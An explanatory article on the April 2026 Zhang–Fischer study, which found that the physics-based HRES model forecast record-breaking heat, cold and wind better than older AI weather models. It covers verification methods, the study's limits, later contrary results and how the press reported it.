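# What the 2026 Geneva–Karlsruhe study of AI weather models means for extreme-weather warnings

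## How weather models produce forecasts and how forecasts become warnings

A weather warning is a public notice of dangerous weather ahead, and almost every warning issued more than a few hours in advance relies on a computer forecast. For decades, those forecasts came from physics-based models, which compute the future state of the atmosphere by solving equations of motion, heat and moisture, a method also called numerical weather prediction. Since 2022, AI weather models have emerged alongside physics-based ones. They are neural networks that learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows from another. They are fast, need little computing power to run, and are often more accurate on average than physics-based models.

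Average accuracy, though, is a poor guide to how a model performs on the rare days when warnings matter. In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, a team based mainly in Geneva and Karlsruhe, reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that a leading physics-based model still forecast record heat, cold and wind better than AI models did. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that AI models that issue probabilities did better on record heat than physics-based models. They attributed much of the disagreement to the kind of forecast that earlier studies had evaluated.

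### Observations and the starting state

Suppose the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a forecast that begins at midnight on a Monday and predicts the temperature in a European city on Thursday afternoon. ECMWF is an intergovernmental body that runs global forecasts for its member states. It first needs measurements of the weather. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes around 60 million available to its forecasting system. Most come from satellites, which detect radiation rather than measuring temperature directly, so scientists have to infer the state of the air from that radiation. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest.

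Even 60 million observations leave gaps, and all of them contain errors. ECMWF therefore takes a short forecast made a few hours earlier, which already includes information from earlier observations, and corrects it towards the new observations. This step is called data assimilation, and ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on the subject calls the result the "analysis", the best available estimate of the current state.

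Suppose the earlier forecast gives a temperature of 30 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 32 °C with a typical error of 0.5 °C. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by one over its squared error. The thermometer then counts four times as much as the forecast, giving 31.6 °C. ECMWF's method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), does something similar for the whole globe at once. It repeatedly adjusts the starting conditions of the short forecast, making only changes consistent with the laws of physics, until that forecast closely matches the observations in both space and time.

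### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores temperature, wind, pressure and humidity for every box. From these values the equations give the rate at which each quantity is changing. The model then moves a few minutes ahead:

new state = old state + time step × rate of change

The model applies the equations again to the new state, and after several hundred steps it reaches Thursday afternoon. It uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a grid box, such as the updraught of a single thunderstorm. ECMWF runs its physics-based ensemble on a grid of about 9 km. Its best-known single forecast, HRES (short for "high resolution"), is the physics-based model that Zhang and colleagues tested. In an upgrade on 12 May 2026, ECMWF removed the duplication between HRES and the ensemble's control forecast, and the former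 HRES continues under the name "control forecast" (ECMWF, 2026).

An AI weather model contains no such equations. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe how they built one at Google DeepMind. They trained it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, using data from 1979 to 2017. The network received two states of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicted the state six hours after the second. A program compared the prediction with the ERA5 state for that time, averaged the squared differences, and slightly changed the network's 36.7 million adjustable numbers to reduce the error. It repeated this over the whole archive. Lam and colleagues gradually lengthened the forecasts from one step to 12, or three days, by feeding the network's predictions back in as input. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips.

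Once trained, the network runs in much the same stepwise way as its physics-based rival, but with far longer strides:

next state = current state + network(current state, state six hours ago)

A ten-day forecast takes forty steps. Each state has 227 values at each of just over a million grid points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 km at the equator). The model captures physics only to the extent that it appears in the patterns of the training data.

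GraphCast and two other models in the April study, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, date from 2022 and 2023. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei Cloud, uses separate networks for different step lengths, including 6 and 24 hours. FuXi, from a team in Shanghai, is built on the transformer, the type of network that underlies chatbots. All three models learned from the same years of ERA5 data and give one value for each place and time. Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not part of the April study, called them an "older generation" when speaking to Tandon (2026) for *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*.

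AI forecasting saves a lot of computing, though how much depends on what one counts. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, included the energy used in training, which many comparisons leave out. Training an AI model takes considerably more energy than running a physics-based forecast, but the savings on each later forecast soon make up for it. They estimate that over a year of use, AI models consume between 21 and 1273 times less energy than physics-based models, but their conclusion applies only to low-resolution forecasts. The savings also don't extend to the whole forecasting process, because an AI model of this kind still needs an analysis to start from. Even ECMWF's own AI ensemble takes its starting state from physics-based data assimilation.

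### ERA5 and HRES-fc0

To grade a forecast, researchers need to know what the weather turned out to be at every grid point. Weather stations are too sparse for that over much of the globe, so most studies treat an analysis as the truth. Two ECMWF products serve this purpose, and their values differ.

ERA5 is a reanalysis, for which ECMWF assimilated observations since 1940 with one fixed version of its system so that the record is consistent from decade to decade. Because it covers such a long period, it uses a coarser grid, about 31 km. HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast, the "forecast at step 0", which Lam and colleagues collected from ECMWF's archive. It has a finer grid of about 9 km and comes from the version of the model ECMWF was running that day. Lam and colleagues checked GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, so that each model began with no error against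 its own reference, and other researchers later did the same.

How much the grid matters depends on the weather. When windstorm Egon approached Dieppe in January 2017, instruments recorded a gust of 40.6 metres per second. The maximum in ERA5 is 32.7. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, reports 38.7 for ERA6, the successor that ECMWF is now producing on a 14 km grid. Some of that gain may come from ERA6's newer model and additional observations, but a coarse grid tends to flatten sharp peaks, and a network trained on ERA5 learns the flattened version. The first ERA6 data should appear towards the end of 2027.

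Zhang and colleagues found the same difference when they counted records. For each place and calendar month, they took the most extreme value in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, then counted the values over land in 2020 that went beyond it. The totals for heat were similar, with 162,751 records in ERA5 and 170,136 in HRES-fc0. For wind, ERA5 had 53,345 and HRES-fc0 had 338,235. Zhang and colleagues suggest that HRES-fc0's finer grid may be the reason. If that is right, many of the extra wind records reflect the difference in resolution rather than unprecedented weather.

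At midnight and noon UTC, ERA5 also uses later observations than HRES-fc0. It includes observations from up to nine hours after its nominal time, while HRES-fc0 uses those from three hours before to three hours after. An AI model that starts from ERA5 at those hours therefore has a little information from after the forecast's start time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the AI models had this advantage in their main comparison. Forecasters could not use it in practice, because even the fastest version of ERA5 is released five days late. For live forecasting, an AI model has to start from an operational analysis instead, so DeepMind further trained a version of GraphCast on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021.

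### Single forecasts and ensembles

Suppose Monday's run gives 38 °C for Thursday afternoon. This is a deterministic forecast, meaning a single value with no statement of uncertainty. It could easily mislead, because the starting state always contains small errors, and in a chaotic atmosphere these can grow into large ones within days.

Forecasters address this by running the model many times. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensemble forecasting, the centre produces 51 forecasts, a control from the best available data and 50 others from slightly altered starting conditions with slightly altered versions of the model. If 12 of those 50 go above 40 °C on Thursday, the estimated chance of exceeding 40 °C is 12/50, or 24%. Researchers call such a forecast probabilistic. Its percentages are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that when the ensemble gives an event a 24% chance, the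 event happens about 24% of the time. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts.

The ensemble also helps show why a single forecast from a physics-based model differs in kind from one from an AI model. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 12 hot members all reach 42 °C, the other 38 reach 37 °C, and these proportions are the true odds. A single physics-based run simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will give either 37 or 42. A network trained to minimise squared error will instead learn to predict 38.2, the average of all 50 members, because its expected squared error is then about 4.6, compared with 6 for predicting 37 and 19 for predicting 42. No member predicted 38.2 °C, and it is below 40 °C despite the 24% chance of exceeding 40 °C. This average of the possible outcomes is called the conditional mean. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations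 of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, add that training on absolute error leads to the median instead, which in this example is 37 °C. Lam and colleagues saw the effect in GraphCast, whose maps grew blurrier at longer lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), while those of HRES did not.

Later AI models produce their own ensembles, and their developers train them to predict the full range of possible outcomes rather than the average. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, starts each step with random noise and refines it into one plausible next state, so repeated runs give different forecasts. WeatherNext 2, which Google released in November 2025, varies its forecasts by adding random numbers to the network's inner layers and needs only one pass through the network for each step.

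### From model output to a warning

A grid box represents an area several kilometres across or more, with a single height above sea level and a rough description of the ground, whereas people in a city live in valleys, on hillsides and between heated walls. Weather services usually correct the model's output statistically before anyone uses it, a step known as post-processing. If past forecasts for the city's weather station have been 1 °C too cool on hot afternoons, the service adds 1 °C. Such corrections can matter when a forecast is near a limit. If three members of Monday's ensemble lie between 39 and 40 °C, the added degree raises the number of members above 40 °C from 12 to 15, and the forecast chance of exceeding 40 °C from 24% to 30%.

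A forecaster at the national weather service then reviews the result. National services add local observations, knowledge of who will use the forecast and, often, finer regional models to ECMWF's global forecast. The Met Office, Britain's national service, says meteorologists validate model output, assess its uncertainty and give clear guidance. It expects them to keep doing this as AI models are introduced, partly because those models may forecast rare or extreme events poorly.

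Most warnings depend on a threshold, a value at which the weather starts to do serious harm. The US National Weather Service's usual criterion for a high wind warning is a sustained wind of at least 40 miles per hour for an hour or more, or gusts of at least 58 miles per hour (about 26 metres per second), although local offices may set other values. Under a simple yes-or-no rule, a single forecast that falls one metre per second short of the threshold is treated the same as a forecast of a calm day. An ensemble gives the forecaster a probability of crossing the threshold. According to ECMWF's user guide *Basic ensemble Products*, the threshold can be the point at which a particular user has to act, such as a wind above 20 metres per second at a height of 10 metres. The service or the user must then decide how high the probability has to be to make acting worthwhile. A 24% chance of reaching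 40 °C might be enough for a hospital to call in extra staff but too low for a city to close its schools.

A warning is useful only if people can act on it in time. Governments use warnings to prepare the public and mobilise disaster teams, and a crane operator or care home manager needs hours or days to get ready. Even an accurate forecast is much less useful if it arrives three days later.

Societies rely most on forecasts and warnings when an event breaks records, because they prepare for what they have seen in recent decades and, as Zhang and colleagues note, tend to suffer most when an event goes well beyond it. Erich Fischer, a co-author of the April study, told Tandon that accurate forecasts are "most needed" before such events because they set early warning systems in motion.

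## What the April 2026 study measured and found

Most earlier tests of AI models on extreme weather used fairly mild thresholds, such as the hottest 5% of values in the test data, because rarer events were too few to average over. Other studies examined single disasters, with mixed results. For example, AI models underestimated the intensity of the strongest tropical cyclones, but GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well. Zhang and colleagues wanted a large sample of weather more extreme than anything in the models' training data, so they looked for records separately in each small patch of land. This gave them tens of thousands of records from a single year.

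Zhang, Fischer and colleagues first released the study as a preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, in August 2025. The journal version, published in April 2026, reached the same main result and added several checks.

### How the study defined a record

The team divided the world's land into 244,450 grid cells, each a quarter of a degree across. A record is a value beyond the ERA5 extreme for that cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. To find the extremes, the team used temperatures 2 metres above the ground and winds at 10 metres, both at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00 UTC. They left out everything south of 60° S because some of the AI models behaved erratically there.

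The study tested forecasts for 2018 and 2020 because its source, the public archive WeatherBench 2, had GraphCast forecasts for only those two years. The archive had FuXi forecasts for only 2020, so most of the results are for that year. ERA5 contains 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. The team tested only values at midnight and noon UTC, or about 179 million values per variable over the year. Roughly one temperature in 1,100 was a heat record. Heat records outnumbered cold records by almost five to one, as expected in a warming climate.

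One of the cells, at 37.5° N, 121° W in California's Central Valley, broke its August heat record in 2020. ERA5 has 4,836 August temperatures for this cell from 1979 to 2017 (39 years, 31 days, four values a day). Suppose the highest of them is 41.0 °C and four August afternoons in 2020 went as follows (all temperatures are invented).

| Afternoon | ERA5 temperature | Forecast made two days earlier | Error |
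|---|---|---|---|
| First | 41.4 °C | 40.9 °C | −0.5 °C |
| Second | 42.2 °C | 41.2 °C | −1.0 °C |
| Third | 41.8 °C | 40.8 °C | −1.0 °C |
| Fourth | 40.5 °C | 41.1 °C | +0.6 °C |

The first three afternoons beat 41.0 °C by 0.4, 1.2 and 0.8 °C, so the cell contributes three heat records. The third afternoon counts even though it was cooler than the second, because the team did not update the threshold after 2017. They reasoned that a model learns nothing from events after its training ends. GraphCast is a partial exception because the version used for its 2020 forecasts had trained on data up to 2019, so some of the 2020 "records" may have been within its training range. If the same heatwave produced three records in each of 100 neighbouring cells, it would add 300 to the total.

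### How the study measured errors

The main measure is the root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − true value)²)

The root-mean-square error squares each error before averaging, so large errors count most. The team calculated it once over all weather and once over records alone, weighting each grid cell by its area. For the three record afternoons in the example, it is √((0.25 + 1 + 1)/3), or about 0.87 °C.

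Forecast bias is the plain average of the errors, with their signs:

bias = average of (forecast − true value)

In the example, the bias is −0.83 °C. Because this is almost as large as the RMSE, nearly all of the error comes from forecasts being too cool. If the model had been too warm as often as too cool, the bias would have been close to zero with the same RMSE.

Neither number says whether the model forecast a record at all. For that, the team used two measures built from hits (a record forecast and observed), misses (a record observed but not forecast) and false alarms (a record forecast but not observed):

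recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Only the second afternoon is a hit, because its forecast of 41.2 °C was above 41.0 °C. The first and third are misses, so recall is one in three. The fourth is a false alarm, which makes precision one in two.

The fourth afternoon has no effect on the RMSE for records because no record occurred, which makes the measure easy to exploit. A model that added 1 °C to every forecast would cut its RMSE on the three records from 0.87 to 0.29 °C. Its error on the fourth afternoon would grow from 0.6 to 1.6 °C, but the measure would not count it. When only days with extreme weather count, forecasters can improve their scores by forecasting extreme weather too often, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that no one should use the RMSE on records as the sole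 criterion.

### Which data counted as the truth

In the main comparison, the team used ERA5 to identify the record-breaking events. They then compared each type of model with its usual reference, ERA5 for the AI models and HRES-fc0 for HRES, as Zhang, Fischer and colleagues described in a 2025 poster, *Numerical Models Still Outperform AI models in Forecasting Record-breaking Events*. This gave HRES a slight advantage. When ERA5 shows exceptional heat, it is partly because ERA5 happens to read high. HRES-fc0 was slightly less extreme at those times, so HRES had slightly milder temperatures to match. The later observations built into ERA5 had the opposite effect and helped the AI models.

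A second comparison used the same data for all the models. The team selected the records from HRES-fc0 and checked every forecast against that dataset. They used "operational" versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from the analysis available to forecasters in real time. The operational GraphCast had extra training on HRES-fc0 data that included 2020, the test year, which should have helped it. Pangu-Weather had no extra training.

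The common data also have a weakness, which affects cold and wind far more than heat. HRES-fc0 has far more wind records than ERA5 and more than three times as many cold records (109,155). At least 70% of its cold records and 84% of its wind records were therefore not records in ERA5, so a network trained only on ERA5 had little chance of forecasting them. The two datasets have similar numbers of heat records, which makes heat the cleanest of the three comparisons.

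### Errors on ordinary weather and on records

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times, but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly every lead time up to ten days.

For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the order reversed, and HRES had a lower RMSE than every AI model at almost all lead times. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed after about five days, though HRES generally stayed ahead. This is awkward for warnings because most people act in the last few days before an event.

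The two results are consistent. Records are so rare that even if the squared errors on heat records were ten times the average, they would make up less than 1% of the total. A model can therefore forecast records badly and still have the lower average error over the year.

The AI models' forecasts were also mostly too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. Across all weather, every model's average temperature bias was within a few tenths of a degree of zero. For records, the graphs in the preprint's supplement, which cover lead times of up to ten days, have scales that extend to about 6 °C too cool for heat and 8 °C too warm for cold. The pattern for heat was much the same in the tropics and at high latitudes, and in every season, even though heat records have different physical causes in different places. The errors of HRES were more evenly split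 between too high and too low.

The further an event went beyond the old record, the further the AI forecasts fell short. The team tested this on forecasts made two days ahead, using events that beat the record by at least 1 °C, then at least 2 °C, and so on up to about 6 °C, or the same number of metres per second for wind. The errors of all three AI models grew almost linearly with this margin, and most of the error was bias. For cold records, the errors of HRES were nearly constant at every margin. For heat and wind, HRES mildly underestimated the events, by far less than the AI models did. The preprint had described the errors of HRES as nearly constant for heat too, so the journal version is slightly less favourable to it.

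The error grows with the size of the event, which may be the study's most worrying result for anyone issuing warnings. Forecasters could easily correct a forecast that was always 1 °C too cool by adding a degree. Correcting a growing error is much harder because they don't know in advance how far the event will exceed the record.

### How often the models forecast a record

Besides underestimating how extreme the records were, the AI models forecast too few of them, so their recall was low. HRES forecast about as many records as HRES-fc0 contained, but slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

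A model could forecast the right number of records and still put them in the wrong places, or on the wrong days. The team therefore recorded a 1 for every cell and time at which a forecast went above the old limit (or below it, for cold) and a 0 for every other, did the same for the true values, and calculated the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that forecast and truth have their records in exactly the same cells at the same times, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the values in the preprint for forecasts made two days ahead, with every model checked against HRES-fc0:

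| Records in 2020 | HRES | GraphCast, operational | Pangu-Weather, operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Cold | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Wind | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

For events this rare, the correlation is very close to the square root of precision times recall. HRES forecast about the right number of heat records, so its precision and recall must both have been about 0.6. Two days ahead, HRES, the best model in the study, correctly forecast the cell and time of roughly six in ten heat records.

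GraphCast was not far behind HRES on heat and cold but much further behind on wind, where the finer grid of HRES-fc0 matters most. Pangu-Weather, which lacked GraphCast's extra training on HRES-fc0, did worse than GraphCast on all three. Much of the difference between the AI models therefore seems to come from their training data, although GraphCast's results may also overstate its skill because its training included 2020.

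The AI models also tended to make the same mistakes. For heat, Pangu-Weather's records had a correlation of 0.49 with GraphCast's but only 0.39 with the truth. Pangu-Weather also agreed more with GraphCast than with the truth on cold and wind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models share biases from their common training data. If so, agreement between these models is weaker evidence that a forecast is right than it might appear.

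Forecasting too few records might be a simple fault. If GraphCast merely ran too cool on hot days, a weather service could shift all its forecasts upwards and recover the missing records. The team tested something close to this with the formula

scaled forecast = forecast + gain × standard deviation of the forecasts

The standard deviation describes how much the forecasts for that cell and month vary. With a gain of 1, every forecast rises by one standard deviation. The model then forecasts more heat records, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. The team varied the gain from −1.5 to 1.5 and plotted precision against recall. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for all three types of record and at every lead time shown. Pangu-Weather and FuXi also did worse than HRES. In a similar test on more moderate extremes, Lam and colleagues had earlier found that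 GraphCast did better than physics-based forecasts.

Unlike the RMSE on records, precision penalises false alarms, so the forecaster's dilemma cannot explain this result. But other ways of counting false alarms have given different rankings. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) rescored the same four models for 2020 on a coarser grid, and their results mostly favoured the AI models.

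### Checks on the result

The team repeated the analysis in several ways to see whether HRES would lose its lead. They first tested 2018, for which they had forecasts from GraphCast and Pangu-Weather but not FuXi. Temperature records, especially in the tropics, depend strongly on El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a natural cycle in the Pacific. The cycle moved from La Niña towards El Niño in 2018 and in the opposite direction in 2020. HRES forecast records better than the AI models in both years.

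The time of day could also have affected the results. The main analysis compared values at midnight and noon UTC with a limit drawn from values at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00 UTC. It found few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia or Australia, probably because the hottest part of the day there falls closer to 6:00 or 18:00 UTC. When the team used lead times of 6 hours, 18 hours and so on, more records appeared in these regions and the ranking stayed the same.

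The monthly rule also compares a hot 31 May only with other May days, most of which fall in a cooler part of spring. The team therefore also compared each day with the 15 days before and after it in the years 1979 to 2017, so a record on 31 May had to be hotter than days up to mid-June as well. This left 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold records in 2020, about 70% of which were also records under the monthly rule. HRES again did better on these records. It also did better when the team kept only the largest record in each cell and month, so that a long heatwave was not counted every day.

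The last check addressed the forecaster's dilemma by selecting events according to the forecasts. The team took all the cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and compared their errors. HRES was more accurate here as well. However, this check covers far fewer events. It also leaves out every case in which HRES forecast a record and GraphCast did not, so it would miss any false alarms that HRES alone raised.

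The preprint already included the 2018 check and the selection by forecast, and the team added the other checks for the journal version. All the checks support the same conclusion, but they mostly vary which records count. None uses different reference data, such as weather station measurements, or includes a newer type of AI model.

### The authors' explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to extrapolation, which means making predictions outside the range of the training data. Neural networks are known to extrapolate poorly in many fields, from image recognition to predicting the properties of proteins. In slides from May 2026, they illustrate the problem with small networks trained on inputs between −2 and 2. The networks fit the training data almost perfectly but behave arbitrarily outside that range.

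The AI weather models' errors were more regular, and the authors say the models behave as if they had an implicit cap near the most extreme value in their training data. In the California example, a model with a strict cap at 41 °C would forecast 41 °C whether the afternoon reached 42 or 45 °C. Its error would be 1 °C at 42 °C and grow by one degree for every extra degree of heat, which would produce the straight line that the team found. In the authors' view, physics-based models have no such limit because their equations still apply when the atmosphere enters a state that nobody has observed before. Sebastian Engelke, who led the study with Zhang, made the same argument in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026).

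The cap is the team's interpretation of the errors, and they did not look for one inside the networks. They call it "soft", and their graphs suggest that for heat it is very soft. In two-day forecasts of events that beat the record by 6 °C or more, every model's average underestimate was below 6 °C, so the forecasts must on average have exceeded the old record. A cap also doesn't easily explain why the operational GraphCast did worse than HRES on records from a year that was part of its training. Even without a cap, a model that learns to predict the average of all possible outcomes would fall further short as events became more extreme. The team accepts that this averaging smooths out features such as sharp wind peaks, but still sees extrapolation as the main problem.

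### Limits of the study

The authors tested only two years, but they expect the result to hold for more recent ones because AI models tend to get worse as the test year moves further from their training years. That argument applies to unchanged models, but developers can retrain theirs on newer data. Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, provide some direct evidence from a third year, 2022. They found that HRES still tended to do best when they scored only the records that occurred, although AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms.

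The study leaves out rain and snow because ERA5's precipitation values have large regional errors and depend heavily on the grid. The findings therefore do not apply directly to flood warnings. Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University, who was not involved, told Tandon that extreme rainfall was an important area for future research.

The team also did not compare any forecast with measurements from weather stations. A station in a valley may record a temperature that neither ERA5 nor HRES-fc0 contains, and the study does not show which model's forecast would have been closest to it.

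Because each cell counts separately, the 162,751 heat records come from a much smaller number of heatwaves. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that future studies make the events independent. The formula behind the graphs' 95% confidence bands does not appear to allow for neighbouring cells breaking records together. If it doesn't, the bands are too narrow. The agreement between 2018 and 2020 is probably better evidence that the result was not due to chance.

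The study's most important limitation for weather services today is its choice of AI models. All of them give a single forecast, and none is recent. Zhang told Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that some of the newest models belong to large technology companies and are not publicly available. By then the team had begun testing AI models that issue probabilities. They suspected that these would have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same ERA5 data. Wessel and colleagues' October 2026 results contradict that expectation for record heat.

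## What the authors and other scientists advised weather services

The April paper contains only a few sentences of advice for weather services. Zhang and colleagues write that AI models need more rigorous verification and development before anyone can rely solely on them for high-stakes uses such as early warning systems. They repeated that sentence word for word in a 2026 conference abstract. In the paper's last paragraph, they call it "vital to fund and run" physics-based and AI models in parallel, and to test both rigorously on the weather that does the most harm.

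The word "solely" means that a service can follow the advice and still use AI in its warnings, as long as it also uses something else. In practice, the advice is mostly to keep paying for physics-based models. Once someone has trained the network, a service that already runs a physics-based model can add AI forecasts cheaply. It would save a lot of money only by switching the physics-based model off, which the authors advise against.

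They say less about how to use AI and physics-based models side by side. They set no standard that an AI model must meet before a service can rely on it alone, such as forecasting a minimum share of records. They also don't say what a forecaster should do if HRES gives 41 °C for Thursday and GraphCast gives 38 °C. Their results are a reason to take the higher figure seriously, but a forecaster who always chose it would raise more false alarms.

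### Advice on testing and training AI models

Engelke, one of the authors, told Tandon that the study offers a protocol for testing AI models on unprecedented weather, and that he hopes other researchers will use it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Traditional forecasting still beats AI for the most extreme weather*, he argued that every new model should be tested this way. He also wanted independent evaluation, because most of the models come from technology companies.

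The same article reports that Nvidia tested its own AI model, Atlas, on Storm Dennis, a rapidly intensifying cyclone that hit the UK and was not in the training data. Mike Pritchard, Nvidia's director of climate simulation research, said the model captured realistically intense winds. This is useful evidence that Atlas can produce a violent storm. But one storm can't show how often the model would miss such events or forecast ones that never happen, which is why the April study used almost 250,000 records from 2020 alone.

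Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add simulated extremes to the training data, and Pritchard made a similar suggestion to Fast Company. Physics-based climate models can generate plausible heatwaves hotter than any on record, and a network could learn from those as well as from real weather. There is some evidence that this kind of training helps. FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. If the approach works, governments will have another reason to fund physics-based models, which would have to supply the simulated weather.

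### How firmly each author put it

Fischer gave the mildest advice. He told Tandon that the result was "not unexpected" and called it a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models "too quickly". He expects AI models to keep improving but thinks they should "not yet" replace traditional models completely.

Zhang was more direct in KIT's press release: "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI." The University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* similarly says that AI models need more evaluation and improvement before anyone uses them "autonomously" in early warning systems. Like the paper, both statements leave room for AI as one source among several.

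Engelke made the strongest claim, saying in the KIT release that AI is a powerful tool but that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events because their forecasts stay reliable in unprecedented conditions. This goes beyond what the study showed, since the physics-based model HRES missed about four in ten heat records two days ahead. In the Geneva release, Zhang said more cautiously that conventional models can "theoretically" represent unprecedented situations.

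The KIT release presents even Engelke's version of the advice as holding only until developers have better training methods or hybrid systems. All of the authors' advice is similarly provisional and can change with new test results.

### Reactions from other scientists and weather services

None of the outside scientists who spoke to Tandon disputed the result. Martin Schultz, a professor of computational earth system science at the University of Cologne, found it "very interesting, but not too surprising". He thinks it justifies keeping physics-based models in operational forecasting despite their "tremendous computational costs". He did not say how much computing would be justified, and the study provides no basis for deciding because it did not estimate the value of better forecasts of record-breaking events.

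Leonardo Olivetti, a PhD student at Uppsala University who has published on AI forecasting, also saw the results as a reason not to rely too heavily on the tested models. But he pointed out that these were an older generation, and that developers of newer models that issue probabilities "claim to better capture extremes". He added that some major forecasting centres already use AI alongside physics-based models. The advice to run both supports those centres' current practice.

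Kyle Hilburn, a research scientist at Colorado State University, pointed out that the study left out rainfall. Extreme rain is hard to observe and to model, he told Tandon, so a fair test would also need better data on how much rain fell.

The clearest reaction from the weather services came from Roland Potthast, who heads the models department at the German weather service, DWD. He told the Science Media Center, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, that combining AI and physics-based models in a hybrid system "seems to be the best way forward", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss study finds AI fails to predict extreme weather events*. This goes further than running the two models in parallel, which leaves the forecaster with two separate forecasts. The April authors also call hybrid models promising, but as a subject for research.

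DWD had already put its own AI model, AICON, into operation in March 2026. DWD trained AICON on 15 years of global analyses from ICON, its physics-based system, at a resolution of 13 km (DWD, 2026). The April results don't transfer directly to AICON. Its training data have a finer resolution than ERA5 but cover far fewer years, so they probably contain fewer extremes.

Gascón Salvador, a scientist at ECMWF, whose model performed best in the study, had made a similar case in *Forecasting the extremes* before the paper appeared. She credited AI with making forecasts more skilful and less likely to jump from one run to the next, but still considered physics-based global models essential for interpretability and robustness. Her concern about interpretability would remain even if AI models became more accurate.

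### Which claims the April data supported

Coverage of the study, and some of the authors' own remarks, conflated three claims: that weather services should not replace physics-based models yet, that they should not issue warnings based on AI alone, and that AI cannot forecast record-breaking weather. The evidence was much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The case against replacing physics-based models was strong in April. A service that swapped HRES for GraphCast, Pangu-Weather or FuXi could have expected worse forecasts of record heat, cold and wind, at least by the study's measures. A second reason, independent of the study, was that these AI models still need a starting state from physics-based data assimilation. Wessel and colleagues found in October that newer AI ensembles were better on record heat, but those ensembles also need such a starting state, and the researchers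 describe AI models as a "key complement" to physics-based ones. The need for a starting state justifies keeping data assimilation and the short forecasts within it, but it doesn't show that a service also needs a ten-day physics-based forecast.

The data also supported the advice not to base warnings on AI forecasts alone, but only for record-breaking events and the models in the study. Those models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, so KIT's conclusion that warnings could come too late or not at all is a reasonable inference. The study didn't test that conclusion directly, because the team evaluated forecasts without applying warning thresholds or having a forecaster review the output.

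Record-breaking weather is also not always the most dangerous. An unusually mild January afternoon can break the January record without hurting anyone, while a July afternoon can be dangerous without breaking any record. For more moderate extremes, some evidence favoured AI. Biegert and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Olivetti and Gabriele Messori in which AI models did slightly better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. HRES missed many records too, so the April results arguably count against basing a warning on any single forecast, whether it comes from an AI or a physics-based model.

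Even in April, AI models could forecast some records. The operational version of GraphCast placed its heat records almost as well as HRES did, although its training had included the test year. Engelke overstated the result when he told Fast Company that the lack of record-breaking events in the training data makes it "almost impossible" for AI models to forecast them.

His own paper is more cautious. It cites GraphCast's good forecast of the 2024 Dubai rain as a sign that a model may handle an event that is new to one place if it has learned from similar events elsewhere. This matters because most records are local, and 42 °C may be unprecedented in one grid cell but ordinary a few hundred kilometres away. In October 2026, the University of Chicago's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* reported that AI models can learn from other regions in this way. This and Wessel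 and colleagues' results on heat leave little support for a general claim that AI can't forecast records.

### Errors in the press coverage

Some outlets reported findings about rain, although the team had left precipitation out of its comparison of AI and physics-based models. The trade magazine Meteorological Technology International reported on 5 May that AI models struggled with "heavy rainfall", and heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models* listed precipitation next to temperature and wind. A flood forecaster who read either article would wrongly believe that the study had tested the models on rain.

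The mistake may have started with the Geneva press release. Its first sentence gives torrential rainfall and supercell thunderstorms as examples of worsening extremes, and the release then raises the question of whether AI can anticipate "such exceptional events". It doesn't specify until further down that the study covered temperature and wind. Meteorological Technology International took its quotations from this release. Those in heise online match the KIT release, which doesn't mention rain but has "record-breaking storms" in its subtitle.

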